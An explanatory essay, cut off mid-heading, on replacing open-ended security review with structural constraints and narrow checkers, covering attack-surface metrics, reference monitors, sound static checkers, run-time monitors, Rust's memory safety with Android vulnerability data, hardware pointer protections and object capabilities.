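# Shrinking the attack surface instead of building smarter reviewers

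## Why does security review seem to need open-ended imagination, and what could replace it?

Security review means examining software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a system do something its owner forbids, such as hand over another customer's records or run a program the outsider chose. A reviewer reads code and design documents and tries to think of possible attacks before somebody else does. The programmer's colleagues and hired specialists do this work, and AI systems now do some of it.

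A different approach is to build software with structural constraints, which are rules in a programming language, a runtime (the machinery that executes programs) or a data format that make a kind of attack impossible to express or carry out, whoever the attacker is. What remains to check is often one fixed question about code or data. A fairly simple program, called a narrow checker, can answer that question without any model of an attacker. Anyone who writes software has a practical interest in how much of the reviewer's work constraints and checkers can take over. The answer also bears on whether an AI that defends computers has to be a general intelligence able to think like the people who attack them.

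### One path against all of them

The reviewer's difficulty has a precise form, which Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), set out with state machines. A state machine has a set of states, some of which it can start in, a set of actions, and a rule for which action leads from which state to which. Its behaviour is the set of all the runs it could ever make. Take two such machines, one that does what the designers intended and one that does what the finished code really does. The trouble lies in the difference between them:

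Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Vul contains every run that the real system permits but the intended system does not. An attack is a sequence of actions that exploits at least one such discrepancy and ends in a state the attacker wants, such as full control of the machine or a defaced website.

Their example is a program that receives a string of text. The designers intend it to process strings of up to 512 characters, and to report an error and stop when a string is longer. The programmer forgets the one line that tests the length. A long enough string then spills past the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can craft one that makes the computer execute instructions hidden in the text.

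A reviewer who wants to call the system secure has the much harder job of showing that no run in Vul leads to harm. A program with just twenty actions has about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps, even before counting the data that goes into each step. Nobody checks them all, so a reviewer picks the few that seem worth thinking about, and choosing them takes imagination. Researchers have run experiments on how often people choose well. Counting past successes doesn't answer this question because, as Howard and colleagues point out, a count of the bugs found leaves out the bugs nobody found, and the attacker may be using one of those.

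A further problem, not visible in the formula, is that Beh(Intend) is rarely written down. It is easy to say what the designers meant for the 512-character string. But much of the intended behavior of a hospital's booking system exists only in the heads of several people who may not agree, so the reviewer is often comparing the code with a guess about what was intended.

### Counting what an attacker can reach

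Even if nobody can list the attacks, reviewers can list the places where attacks begin. A system's attack surface consists of the inputs, interfaces and stored data that an attacker can reach and use. Michael Howard of Microsoft started from an informal list of 17 Windows features that offered likely openings, including open network sockets, weak access rules, dynamic web pages and enabled guest accounts. He and his co-authors added three more and scored five versions of Windows on all twenty. Windows Server 2003, as installed, scored far better than its predecessors. Switching on its built-in web server raised the score only a little, whereas adding the web server to Windows NT 4.0 had raised it dramatically, and Windows 2000 came with the web server already running. The researchers found these differences consistent with anecdotal evidence about which versions were safer, which is thin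 support, and they offered the method as a first step.

Four years later a group at Carnegie Mellon University that again included Jeannette Wing turned the list into a procedure. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, sort what an attacker can use into methods (the functions through which data enters or leaves the program), channels (such as network sockets) and untrusted data items (files, cookies or database records that the attacker and the program both have access to). A plain count would mislead, since a function that runs with full administrator rights is a better prize than one that runs with few. So each item gets a weight, the damage an attacker could do through it divided by the effort of gaining access to it:

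der(item) = damage potential ÷ effort

attack surface = ( Σ der(methods), Σ der(channels), Σ der(data items) )

The privilege of a method, the protocol of a channel and the type of a data item determine the damage potential. The access rights an attacker must first acquire determine the effort. One compares two similar programs separately on their sums for methods, channels and data items. With made-up scores, a function with damage potential 5 that anyone on the network can call (effort 1) contributes 5/1 = 5. If the same function requires an administrator's login (effort 4), it contributes 5/4 = 1.25. The login requirement cuts the function's contribution by three quarters, and nobody has to change the function's code or know whether it contains a flaw.

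Manadhata and colleagues applied the method to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They tested its assumptions by surveying twenty expert system administrators and statistically analyzing two years of Microsoft security bulletins. They acknowledge that the measurement does not represent code quality, so a program with a small attack surface may still have many vulnerabilities. They also acknowledge that it leaves out side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use, and that their published figures are underestimates because they lacked a tool to trace how data travels from one function to the next.

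The attack surface metric requires no assumption about the attacker's skill or resources, and one can shrink an attack surface without foreseeing a single attack. But a smaller surface only reduces the number of places where a reviewer has to look. Reviewing a server with one open port is less work than reviewing a server with forty, but it is still open-ended because there is no limit to the sequences of messages that can arrive at that port.

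### The small part that has to be right

Designers had already faced this problem in the late 1960s, when many users began to share one computer. Much of the work on security then consisted of trying to find everything that could go wrong with a system and correcting the flaws one at a time. The researchers concluded that this did not work and that they needed a model of how to build a secure system from the start. The model that won acceptance was the reference monitor, and the usual source for it is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the Electronic Systems Division of the US Air Force.

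A reference monitor stands between the subjects of a system (its users and running programs) and its objects (files, network connections and so on), and it allows or refuses each request. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* pairs it with a specification of who may do what, which the monitor enforces. No program may be able to tamper with the monitor, every access must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The third requirement makes review easier, because a reader who wants to know whether one user can open another's files has to read only the monitor and what it depends on, even if the thousands of other programs on the machine are badly written.

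Engineers call that portion the trusted computing base, meaning the code and hardware that must be correct for a given security property to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy. What the base includes depends on the property. If the property is that no user reads another user's files, the base includes the monitor, the processor, and the part of the operating system that starts the monitor, but not the spreadsheet program. If the property is that the quarterly accounts add up, the base also includes the spreadsheet program.

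Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles that people still teach. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design as small and simple as possible, because a simpler design is easier to test and validate, as *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* notes. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the powers the job needs. This limits the damage from attacks that reviewers fail to foresee, because an attacker who takes over a component gains only the powers that component had. Fail-safe defaults means basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", as the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* put it. The designer can then list the good requests, which they already know, instead of having to anticipate every bad one.

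A hurried programmer can ignore all eight of these principles, though. Unlike good advice, a structural constraint is enforced, because a program that violates it won't compile, load, or run.

### Could the reviewer be a narrow AI?

Whether a machine could take over the reviewer's job, and what kind of machine, depends on what the job involves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could arrive as a collection of services rather than a single general agent with its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task, some far better than any human.

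Drexler's leading example is translation. A translator takes in a text, puts out a text, and then the episode ends. The work may call for deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but if the developers optimise the system for both quality and low resource use, all its computation will go into translating. Drexler compares this with ordinary engineering, where a vehicle built for speed, such as a race car, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Every ability uses resources, so optimisation that penalises resource use will remove abilities the task does not use. For this to work, he says, the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and must penalise both resource use and any effects outside the task.

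Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. That was true of the dedicated translation systems of 2019, but people now get good translations from general-purpose language models that also plan routes and write software. Builders evidently found it cheaper to make one broad system than many narrow ones. The underlying claim, that a bounded task does not inherently require general abilities, may well still hold, because it concerns what the task needs rather than what the market supplies.

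The worry about security review is that its limits exist only on paper. Like translation, it seems to be a bounded task that takes in a program, returns a list of flaws, and ends. But the standard for a good translation doesn't change as the translator improves, whereas an attacker studies the defence and changes plan. A list of flaws is therefore complete only relative to everything an attacker might try, which could involve the timing of a processor, a bug in a library three suppliers away, or the habits of the people at the help desk. Because all of this is relevant to the review, the pressure that strips unneeded abilities from a translator would instead favour a broader reviewer with each new trick, until the reviewer had a working model of the attacker's aims, means and next move. A system that could do this for any target would be close to a general intelligence, and under different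 instructions it would also be a very good attacker.

Some of Drexler's writing on security supports the worry. To keep the world stable in the presence of hostile superintelligent systems, he proposes holding design contests well in advance, in which red teams invent attacks and blue teams devise measures to block them. He says thorough exploration would require a good working approximation to "technological completion", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for roughly the point at which people have developed every important capability that technology allows. It is hard to think of a more open-ended task, though Drexler is discussing the physical security of a civilisation, and a code reviewer's task is narrower.

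Drexler could reply with his distinction between how much a system knows and how broad its goals are. On his account, a reviewer could know everything about attackers and still be a service that returns its report and stops. That is a fair answer to someone who fears a defensive AI with long-range plans of its own, but it does little for someone who fears the capability itself, which remains available to whoever uses the service next. Much of the disagreement about defensive AI depends on which of these two fears a person has.

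Drexler briefly mentions a way to avoid the choice. He notes that practical operating systems can already offer mathematically provable security guarantees, and gives the example of seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose developers established properties of its code with machine-checked proofs. He calls such guarantees "unhackable", which is too strong, because a proof covers only the stated property and the assumed hardware. But the proof doesn't involve an imagined attacker, and the program that checks it is far from a general intelligence.

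### What a checker gains by refusing

It may seem odd that a simple program could do what a clever person cannot, especially given Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property.

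The reasoning is short for one property that matters in security, which is that a program never reaches outside an array. An array is a numbered row of storage cells. If its length is 10, the valid positions run from 0 to 9, and a program that writes to position 12 overwrites something else, much as the overlong string did. Suppose someone had a perfect tester for this property. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P inside a harmless simulation and then reads position 5 of an array of length 1. The new program reaches outside the array exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the tester to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

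The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes rejects good programs. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks its rule, even if it rejects some that obey it. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a sound checker's usefulness depends on how many ordinary programs pass, or would pass after a little rewriting.

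Here is about the simplest checker that does real work. For each variable it keeps a range, the lowest and the highest value the variable could have at that point, and it keeps nothing else. It accepts an array access only if the whole range of the index fits inside the array. Give it this fragment, where the array a has length 10 and the number i has come in from the network:

if 0 ≤ i and i < 10, then read a[i]

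Before the test, the range of i is unlimited in both directions. After the test, the range is 0 to 9, which fits, so the checker accepts. Without the test, the range stays unlimited and the checker rejects. It doesn't matter who sent i or why. The range 0 to 9 represents every message that could pass the test, including ones no reviewer would have thought of, which is how a finite check can cover an unlimited number of attacks.

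In a harder case, the array has length 1, so the only valid index is 0. The program takes a non-negative whole number n of any size, divides n*n + n by 2, and uses the remainder as the index to read from the array.

| Expression | Range the checker computes | Values that really occur |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0 upward | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| n*n | 0 upward | 0, 1, 4, 9, … |
| n*n + n | 0 upward | 0, 2, 6, 12, … |
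| (n*n + n) mod 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The access is safe for every n. The number n*n + n equals n*(n + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the product is even and the remainder is 0. A human reviewer sees this in a few seconds. The checker tracks only ranges, which can't record that a number is even, so it computes a final range of 0 to 1, which does not fit in an array of length 1. It rejects this safe program because a sound checker must reject any access it can't prove safe.

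The program's author has to work around the rejection, which is easy in this case. The author can write 0 as the index, or add a test that the index is below 1. The test never fails and adds one comparison each time the program runs. Alternatively, someone could improve the checker to consider odd and even n separately, and it would then accept the original program. Such improvements could continue forever, because every sound checker that always finishes must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only a finite number, adding a list of those exceptions would make it the perfect tester that Rice's theorem rules out.

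A clever reviewer tries to determine whether a program is safe however it was written, which is impossible in general. A narrow checker only checks whether the author has written the program so that its safety follows by one simple kind of reasoning. This works even if the author is an attacker, because a malicious program has to satisfy the same rule as an honest one.

This holds only for that rule, and a program whose indexes are all in range can still email the customer list to a stranger. The checker is also now part of the trusted computing base. In many programming languages the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1, so a checker that assigned the range 0 to 1 to every remainder after division by two would be unsound for negative numbers, and an attacker who noticed could get an out-of-range access past it. But this mistake is in one small program, and fixing it once fixes it for all the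 code the checker will examine.

### What a monitor can stop at run time

The range checker works before the program starts. For many rules, watching the program as it runs and halting it just before a forbidden step is more convenient, as reference monitors and firewalls do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of all such mechanisms. He starts from the information a monitor has, which is the steps the program has taken so far and the one it is about to take. The monitor has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with other inputs.

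Any policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions. The verdict on a run must depend on that run alone. Once a partial run violates the policy, nothing that happens later can undo the violation, because the program might stop right there. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists use the term "safety property" for a policy that meets all three conditions. It means that nothing bad ever happens, where the bad thing would occur at a definite step. One example, from Basin and colleagues (2012), who later refined the setting, is access rules that depend on what a program has already done.

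Access control meets the conditions, since the bad thing is an attempt at an operation without the right to it. Restrictions on the flow of information fail the first condition. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints 0. Whether it has leaked the secret depends on whether it would have printed 1 had the secret been different, and a record of the actual run can't show that. Mechanisms that claim to stop leaks at run time enforce a stricter rule that implies there is no leak. Schneider warns that such a rule may also forbid harmless runs, which is the same trade-off as with the range checker. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside his result because they work from a program's text and can reason about all its possible runs, and he left open how much more they could enforce.

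Whether an availability policy is a safety property depends on how it is stated. "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, because any wait so far might still end. "Nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is one, but a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in execution steps instead. So such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Other researchers have since proved that a monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

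Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program from an unknown source may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where the program may do anything except send, and an attempt to send ends the run. The monitor contains no model of a thief or a motive, but it stops every theft that takes this form, including those that nobody has invented yet. It also stops a harmless program that reads its own settings file and then sends a greeting. Several such monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, so designers can build a complicated policy from parts that are each easy to read.

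Defining "send" still takes some imagination. The rule works only if the definition covers every way a program could get a message out, and Schneider observes that some of these may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Finding them takes detailed knowledge of the system and some suspicion. This is still a smaller task than foreseeing attacks, because the ways to send depend on the system rather than on attackers' plans, so people can list them once and correct the list when they find an omission.

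The program must also be unable to change the monitor. The monitor stores its state in memory, and a program that can write to that memory can change "file read" back to "no file read" and then send any data. This can happen even if the program isn't malicious. If its language lets a bad array index overwrite neighbouring memory, an outsider who finds one missing length test, like the one in the 512-character example, may be able to make the program change the monitor's state.

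## What does a memory-safe language take off the reviewer's list?

A monitor that keeps its state in the same memory as the program it watches depends on that program to handle memory correctly. So does almost any other defence inside a program. Even a login check stores its result in a few bytes that a memory error could overwrite. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it has obtained and not yet released. Some languages provide this guarantee for ordinary code, but C and C++, which were used to write most of the world's operating systems and browsers, do not.

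### Overflows and stale pointers

When a C program allocates a block of memory, it receives a pointer, the address of the block's first byte. The pointer doesn't record how large the block is or whether the program has already released it. The programmer has to keep track of both.

Losing track of the length leads to a buffer overflow, as with the 512-character string. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of a function the program will call later, the sender can choose bytes that make the program call something else.

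A use-after-free occurs when a program uses a block of memory it has already released. Suppose a user logs out and the program releases the block that held the user's record, whose first byte marks administrators, but a pointer to the block remains. Another part of the program then reuses the block for the text of an incoming message. If an attacker starts the message with the byte that marks an administrator, any code that still follows the old pointer will treat the attacker as an administrator. Reviewers find this flaw hard to spot because the release and the later use can be thousands of lines apart, and each looks fine on its own.

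Here is a short case in C:

```
int *list = malloc(3 * sizeof(int));
list[0] = 5;
int *first = &list[0];
list = realloc(list, 1000 * sizeof(int));
printf("%d\n", *first);
```

The program allocates space for three numbers, and `first` points to the first of them. It then calls `realloc` to make room for a thousand. If the block can't grow where it is, `realloc` copies the numbers to a new block and frees the old one, but `first` still points to the old one. A C compiler accepts this, perhaps with a warning. The program may pass its tests, because on some runs the block has space to grow.

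Rust is a language that grew up at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and reached version 1.0 in 2015. The same mistake in Rust looks like this:

```
let mut list = vec![5, 6, 7];
let first = &list[0];
list.push(8);
println!("{}", first);
```

This program does not compile. The compiler reports that the third line cannot borrow `list` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable.

### How the compiler decides

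That message comes from a few rules. The most basic is ownership: every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable. The compiler inserts an instruction that releases the value's memory where the owner goes out of scope. Programmers don't write the release themselves, so they can't do it too early or twice. If `a` owns a list and the programmer writes `let b = a`, ownership moves to `b`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `a`. Otherwise both variables would release the same memory.

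Code can read a value without taking ownership of it by borrowing it through a reference. At any point, a value can have any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it, but never both. In the example, `first` is a read-only reference. `push` needs a reference that can change the list, because it adds an element and may have to move the list in memory. The last line still uses `first`, so the two references would overlap. Swapping the last two lines lets the program compile, because nothing then uses `first` after the list grows.

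A reference's lifetime is the stretch of the program over which it has to stay valid. The compiler works out the lifetimes and checks that nothing releases or moves the value in the meantime. When a reference passes from one function to another, the compiler relies on what the function's first line declares, as in this one:

```
fn longer<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str
```

The function takes two pieces of text and returns a reference to the longer one. The mark `'a` means that the result is valid only as long as both inputs are. The compiler checks the function's body against this line once, then checks every caller against the line alone. A C function's declaration doesn't include this information, so a reviewer looking for a use-after-free must follow the pointer into every function that receives it and into the functions those call.

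Rust also applies the rule about readers and writers to threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. If one thread changes data while another reads or changes it, the result can be an unintended mix of values. Programmers call this a data race, and ordinary Rust code cannot contain one.

Array positions need different treatment, because the compiler usually can't know what number will arrive from the network. Rust accepts the program and adds a test that compares the position with the array's length, much as the author of a program rejected by the range checker could do by hand. The compiler leaves out tests it can prove unnecessary. If the position is out of range, the program stops before it touches the memory. An attacker who can trigger one of these stops can still take a service offline, so crashes remain on the reviewer's list.

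Like any sound checker, Rust's compiler rejects some programs that would have been fine. A well-known example is the doubly linked list, in which each element points to the next element and the previous one, so most elements have two others pointing at them and no obvious single owner. Java and Python avoid this difficulty with a garbage collector, a part of the runtime that finds memory no pointer leads to and releases it. Garbage collection takes memory and can cause pauses, which often makes it unsuitable for an operating system's core. A Rust programmer who wants a fast doubly linked list usually writes some unsafe code.

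### What unsafe code still permits

Unsafe code is the marked part of a memory-safe program in which the programmer, not the compiler, answers for memory safety. In Rust the mark is the word `unsafe` in front of a block. Inside the block a programmer may follow a raw pointer, which is a bare address as in C, and may call functions that are themselves unsafe. Borrowing rules for ordinary references still apply there. The following line reads element `i` of a list without the usual test:

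```
let x = unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(i) };
```

If `i` is too large, the program reads memory past the end of the array, just as a C program would. Programmers customarily add a comment that starts with SAFETY and explains why this can't happen, for example because the loop above keeps `i` below the length.

A reviewer can search a million lines for the word `unsafe` and begin there, but also needs to read some code outside the unsafe blocks. The reason given in a block's comment may depend on a stored length that a function elsewhere, with no unsafe code in it, can set to any number. That function can make the block wrong even if nobody edits the block. Rust programmers therefore make such a length private to a small module, so that code outside the module can't change it. The reviewer then reads the whole module, which is longer than the block but far shorter than the program. For memory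 safety, the trusted computing base of a Rust program consists of these modules, the compiler, the unsafe parts of the standard library, the hardware and any C libraries the program calls.

### Google's count on Android

Google's Android team adopted Rust as a direct alternative to C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Vander Stoep puts the usual industry share at 70%, and Android was above that from 2019 to 2021. His data covers changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including open-source code from outside Google. The post appeared in November, but he expected the full-year figure to change little because Android has a 90-day patch window.

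Google reduced the share of flaws that involve memory safety by concentrating on new code rather than replacing its old C and C++. Translating the old code is a separate and expensive job. In the first three quarters of 2025, its developers added slightly more Rust to the platform than C++, after subtracting deleted lines. The falling share is ambiguous evidence, because it would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common. The number of flaws per million lines is more informative.

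Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release and requested a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-48530) mainly so that the fix would get priority. Vander Stoep calls it a near-miss. Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, places guard pages around large blocks, and a program that touches a guard page crashes at once. This made the overflow impossible to exploit on phones that use Scudo. It also helped engineers notice the flaw, but the crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Google is still trying to make Scudo mandatory for other phone makers.

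### Is it really a thousand times fewer?

One flaw in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, while Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. The ratio is about 5,000, so the claim of "more than 1000x" in Vander Stoep's post leaves some room for error.

A single event is very little to base a rate on. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing at most one flaw is

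e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

and this falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.6. The probability of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.03. The 95% interval for the expected number of flaws is therefore about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing the upper end by 5 million lines gives about 1.1 flaws per million, still some 900 times fewer than in C and C++. So chance in a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

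The interval doesn't account for undiscovered flaws. This matters because researchers and attackers have searched the C and C++ code behind the figure for many years, while most of Android's Rust is new. The table shows how many flaws the Rust code would have to contain for the ratio to shrink.

| Memory-safety flaws in 5 million lines of Rust | Flaws per million lines | Times fewer than C and C++ |
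|---|---|---|
| 1, the number found | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 5.6, the upper end of the interval | 1.1 | 900 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 200 | 40 | 25 |

The last row is a reference point. About 4% of the code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C and the rest had none, there would be about 200 flaws. The language rules alone would then account for a 25-fold reduction, and anything beyond that would need another explanation. Vander Stoep thinks unsafe Rust is much safer than C. He suggests this is because most of the compiler's checks stay on, programmers can reason about a small enclosed piece of code, and reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks, but he says Google doesn't know for sure. Undiscovered flaws could also explain part of the gap.

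The two bodies of code also do different jobs. Some of the old C and C++ predates modern testing tools, and a better comparison would follow new C++ and new Rust from the same teams for the same number of years. The post doesn't include that comparison for vulnerabilities. Google counted the lines and the flaws itself, and the people reporting the result had chosen Rust. A 25-fold reduction seems a cautious reading. The true figure would be as low as a hundredfold only if the Rust code contained 49 more flaws that nobody has noticed, which is possible but would be surprising in software that so many people attack.

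### Review times and rollbacks

Google does compare new Rust with new C++ in code review. Vander Stoep used only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and compared changes of similar size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions before approval, a difference that has held since 2023, and spent about 25% less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often as their C++ counterparts. A rollback withdraws a change that was already accepted, usually because something broke.

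Developers were not assigned a language at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work. A C++ change is more likely to touch old, tangled code, which takes longer to review in any language. On the other hand, a line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++, so comparing changes of the same size slightly favours C++. Review time for Rust fell markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that this was due to the team's growing experience.

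These are everyday reviews by colleagues, and security is only one of the things they look for. Memory-safety flaws fell by a factor of dozens or more, but review time fell by only a quarter, presumably because reviewers spend most of their time on questions the compiler can't settle, above all whether the change does what it should. The lower rollback rate suggests that reviewers also miss fewer problems, or that the changes have fewer problems to begin with.

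### Where Rust has failed

Google's near-miss was in unsafe code, and so were the failures that have attracted most attention elsewhere. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes vulnerabilities that a language model from the AI company Anthropic found when asked to look for them. One was in a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides a physical computer into several virtual ones, called guests. Cloud companies rely on such monitors to keep their customers apart. This monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but an unsafe operation in it let a malicious guest write outside its own memory and into the monitor's. Carlini and colleagues point out that a monitor can't do without such operations, because it has to use raw pointers to deal with the hardware.

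The model could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, but it failed to build a working exploit to take control of it. By contrast, it produced working exploits 181 times in a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox. One failure against one monitor is only weak evidence that memory-safe programs are harder to exploit.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. It was very probably Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor, which is written in Rust. On the same day, Amazon Web Services published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a bulletin in which it thanks Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker. The bulletin doesn't link Firecracker to the unnamed monitor, so the identification is an inference.

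A Firecracker guest exchanges data with a virtual device, such as a disk, through a queue in memory, and it declares the queue's size while setting the device up. According to Anthropic's list of disclosed vulnerabilities (2026), the flaw arose because the guest could still change the size after the device had started. The release notes for the repaired version, *Firecracker v1.14.4*, state that the monitor now refuses changes to the queue outside a short window during set-up, as an older part of the program already did. The repair therefore enforces the order of steps. The flaw resembles the earlier example of the stored length, where an unsafe block goes wrong because other code let a number change.

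The practical damage seems to have been small. An attacker needed full control of the guest, and the flaw affected only users who had switched on an optional feature. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS says none of its services were affected, and the public GCVE record (2026) lists exploitation as "none".

Firecracker's developers reported a similar flaw in 2019, when a faulty length check in another virtual device let a guest read and write the monitor's memory just past the end of the guest's own region (quoted by Alexander, 2022, on an Openwall mailing list). Rust doesn't prevent this when the check guards a raw pointer. Human auditors spent 30 person-days on a related set of Rust libraries for building virtual machine monitors for X41 D-Sec's *Code Review of the Rust VMM Project* (2023). They found no vulnerabilities, only six issues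 with no direct effect on security. Nothing indicates that they examined the code where the 2026 flaw appeared, so they can't be said to have missed it.

The Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, got its first catalogued vulnerability in Rust code in December 2025. The bug was in Binder, a driver that parts of Android use to communicate. Debian's *CVE-2025-68260* reproduces the unsafe line and its SAFETY comment. The line removes an element from a doubly linked list, a structure that Rust's ownership rules handle badly. According to the comment, the element is either in this list or in none. But it could be in a different list that another thread was working on, so two threads could change the same pointers at once. The compiler would have rejected such sharing in ordinary code, but here the only safeguard was the programmer's comment, which the compiler doesn't check.

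Sources disagree about how serious this vulnerability was. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says that it doesn't allow data theft or a takeover. But OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which assumes a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Corrupted pointers inside a kernel can sometimes lead to more than a crash, so the score may reflect what could happen, while the article describes what people have seen. The article also notes that the kernel's maintainers announced more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code at the same time. That comparison is unfairly favorable to Rust, because the kernel has tens of millions of lines of C and very little Rust.

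In each of these cases a reviewer would have had a small area of code to start with, and in Binder a written claim to test. That is easier than searching a whole kernel, but it still takes skill, because the reviewer has to imagine an order of events that makes the claim false. Two threads with unlucky timing can do that without an attacker.

Anthropic's list also suggests what would be left for the reviewer if every program were memory-safe. By early November 2026 it contained 95 CVE records, and about two thirds were out-of-bounds accesses or uses after free. One of these was at a line in a Rust file of Suricata, a network-monitoring program that mixes Rust and C, but the list doesn't give the cause. The share of memory flaws across all software is probably lower, since Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on them, partly because they are easy to verify. The remaining third includes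 logic flaws that memory safety doesn't prevent, such as those that let attackers forge certificates or skip logins. Gitoxide, a Rust version of the programmers' tool Git, is on the list because a malicious code repository could make it run commands on the user's computer.

### Protection for old C code

Hardware can give C programs some of the same protection without a change of language. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces the plain memory address with a longer pointer that includes the limits of its block and what the program may do there. A hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine. If a program overwrites any part of the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and will no longer follow the pointer. The processor checks the limits on every access, so an overflow stops at the end of the block.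 Preventing use after free requires additional software that finds old pointers to a released block and disables them before the block is reused. Programmers have to recompile their code for CHERI and sometimes adjust it. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, has built a CHERI prototype called Morello.

Memory tagging takes fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. The processor keeps a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory and stores a matching tag in the unused upper part of each pointer. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the program stops. The allocator can give neighbouring blocks different tags, which catches an overflow into the next block, and it can change a block's tag on release, which catches stale pointers. With only 16 possible tags, an attacker's pointer to an arbitrary block has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of having the right tag. Apple's Memory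 Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart and with measures to stop attackers from learning the tags.

Either design leaves the flaw in the code, but an attempt to exploit it normally causes a crash, as with the guard pages around CrabbyAVIF's memory. A reviewer can then treat many memory errors in old C code as threats to availability instead of ways to take over the machine. The processor makes these checks on code written in any language, so they also cover unsafe blocks in Rust.

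## What can a reviewer leave unread in a capability-safe language?

Memory safety prevents a program from making up a pointer, but it doesn't limit which operating system calls the program can make. A function that formats dates, written in safe Rust or Java, can also read the user's private files and send them to a stranger. To rule this out, a reviewer has to read the function, everything it calls, and the rest of the program, including packages other people wrote.

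The date function has this power through ambient authority, the power that code has merely because of where it runs or who started it. Most operating systems let every line of a program do whatever the user who started it may do. In a capability-safe language, code can use a file or a network connection only if other code has given it a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. If the date function receives only a date, a reviewer worried about the files can leave it unread.

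### References that carry permission

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that kept a list of capabilities for each computation. In an object-oriented language, a program consists of objects, which bundle data with functions, called methods, that other code can call. If the language is also memory-safe, it needs less machinery than that operating system, because code can already call an object's methods only if it has a reference to the object. The object-capability model makes those references the only permissions. For example, a file is an object, and code can't read it without a reference to it.

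Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, presented the model together with a programming language called E and CapDesk, a desktop written in E to resist viruses. In his model an object can get a reference to another object in only four ways:

- It had the reference when the program started.
- It created the other object.
- Its own creator gave it the reference.
- An object with references to both introduced them, by passing one to a method of the other.

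A reviewer who wants to know what could change a file can start with the objects that have a reference to it and trace where they pass that reference. The reviewer can skip code that never receives the reference.

Code can also affect a file it has no reference to, by calling an object that has one. Suppose a log object has the only reference to a file, and its one public method adds a line at the end. Any code that has a reference to the log can add lines but can't erase them. Miller distinguishes permission, which an object gets from its own references, from authority, which includes every effect it can cause through other objects. To find out what authority the log gives its callers, a reviewer has to read the log's code but not the callers' code.

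### The confused deputy

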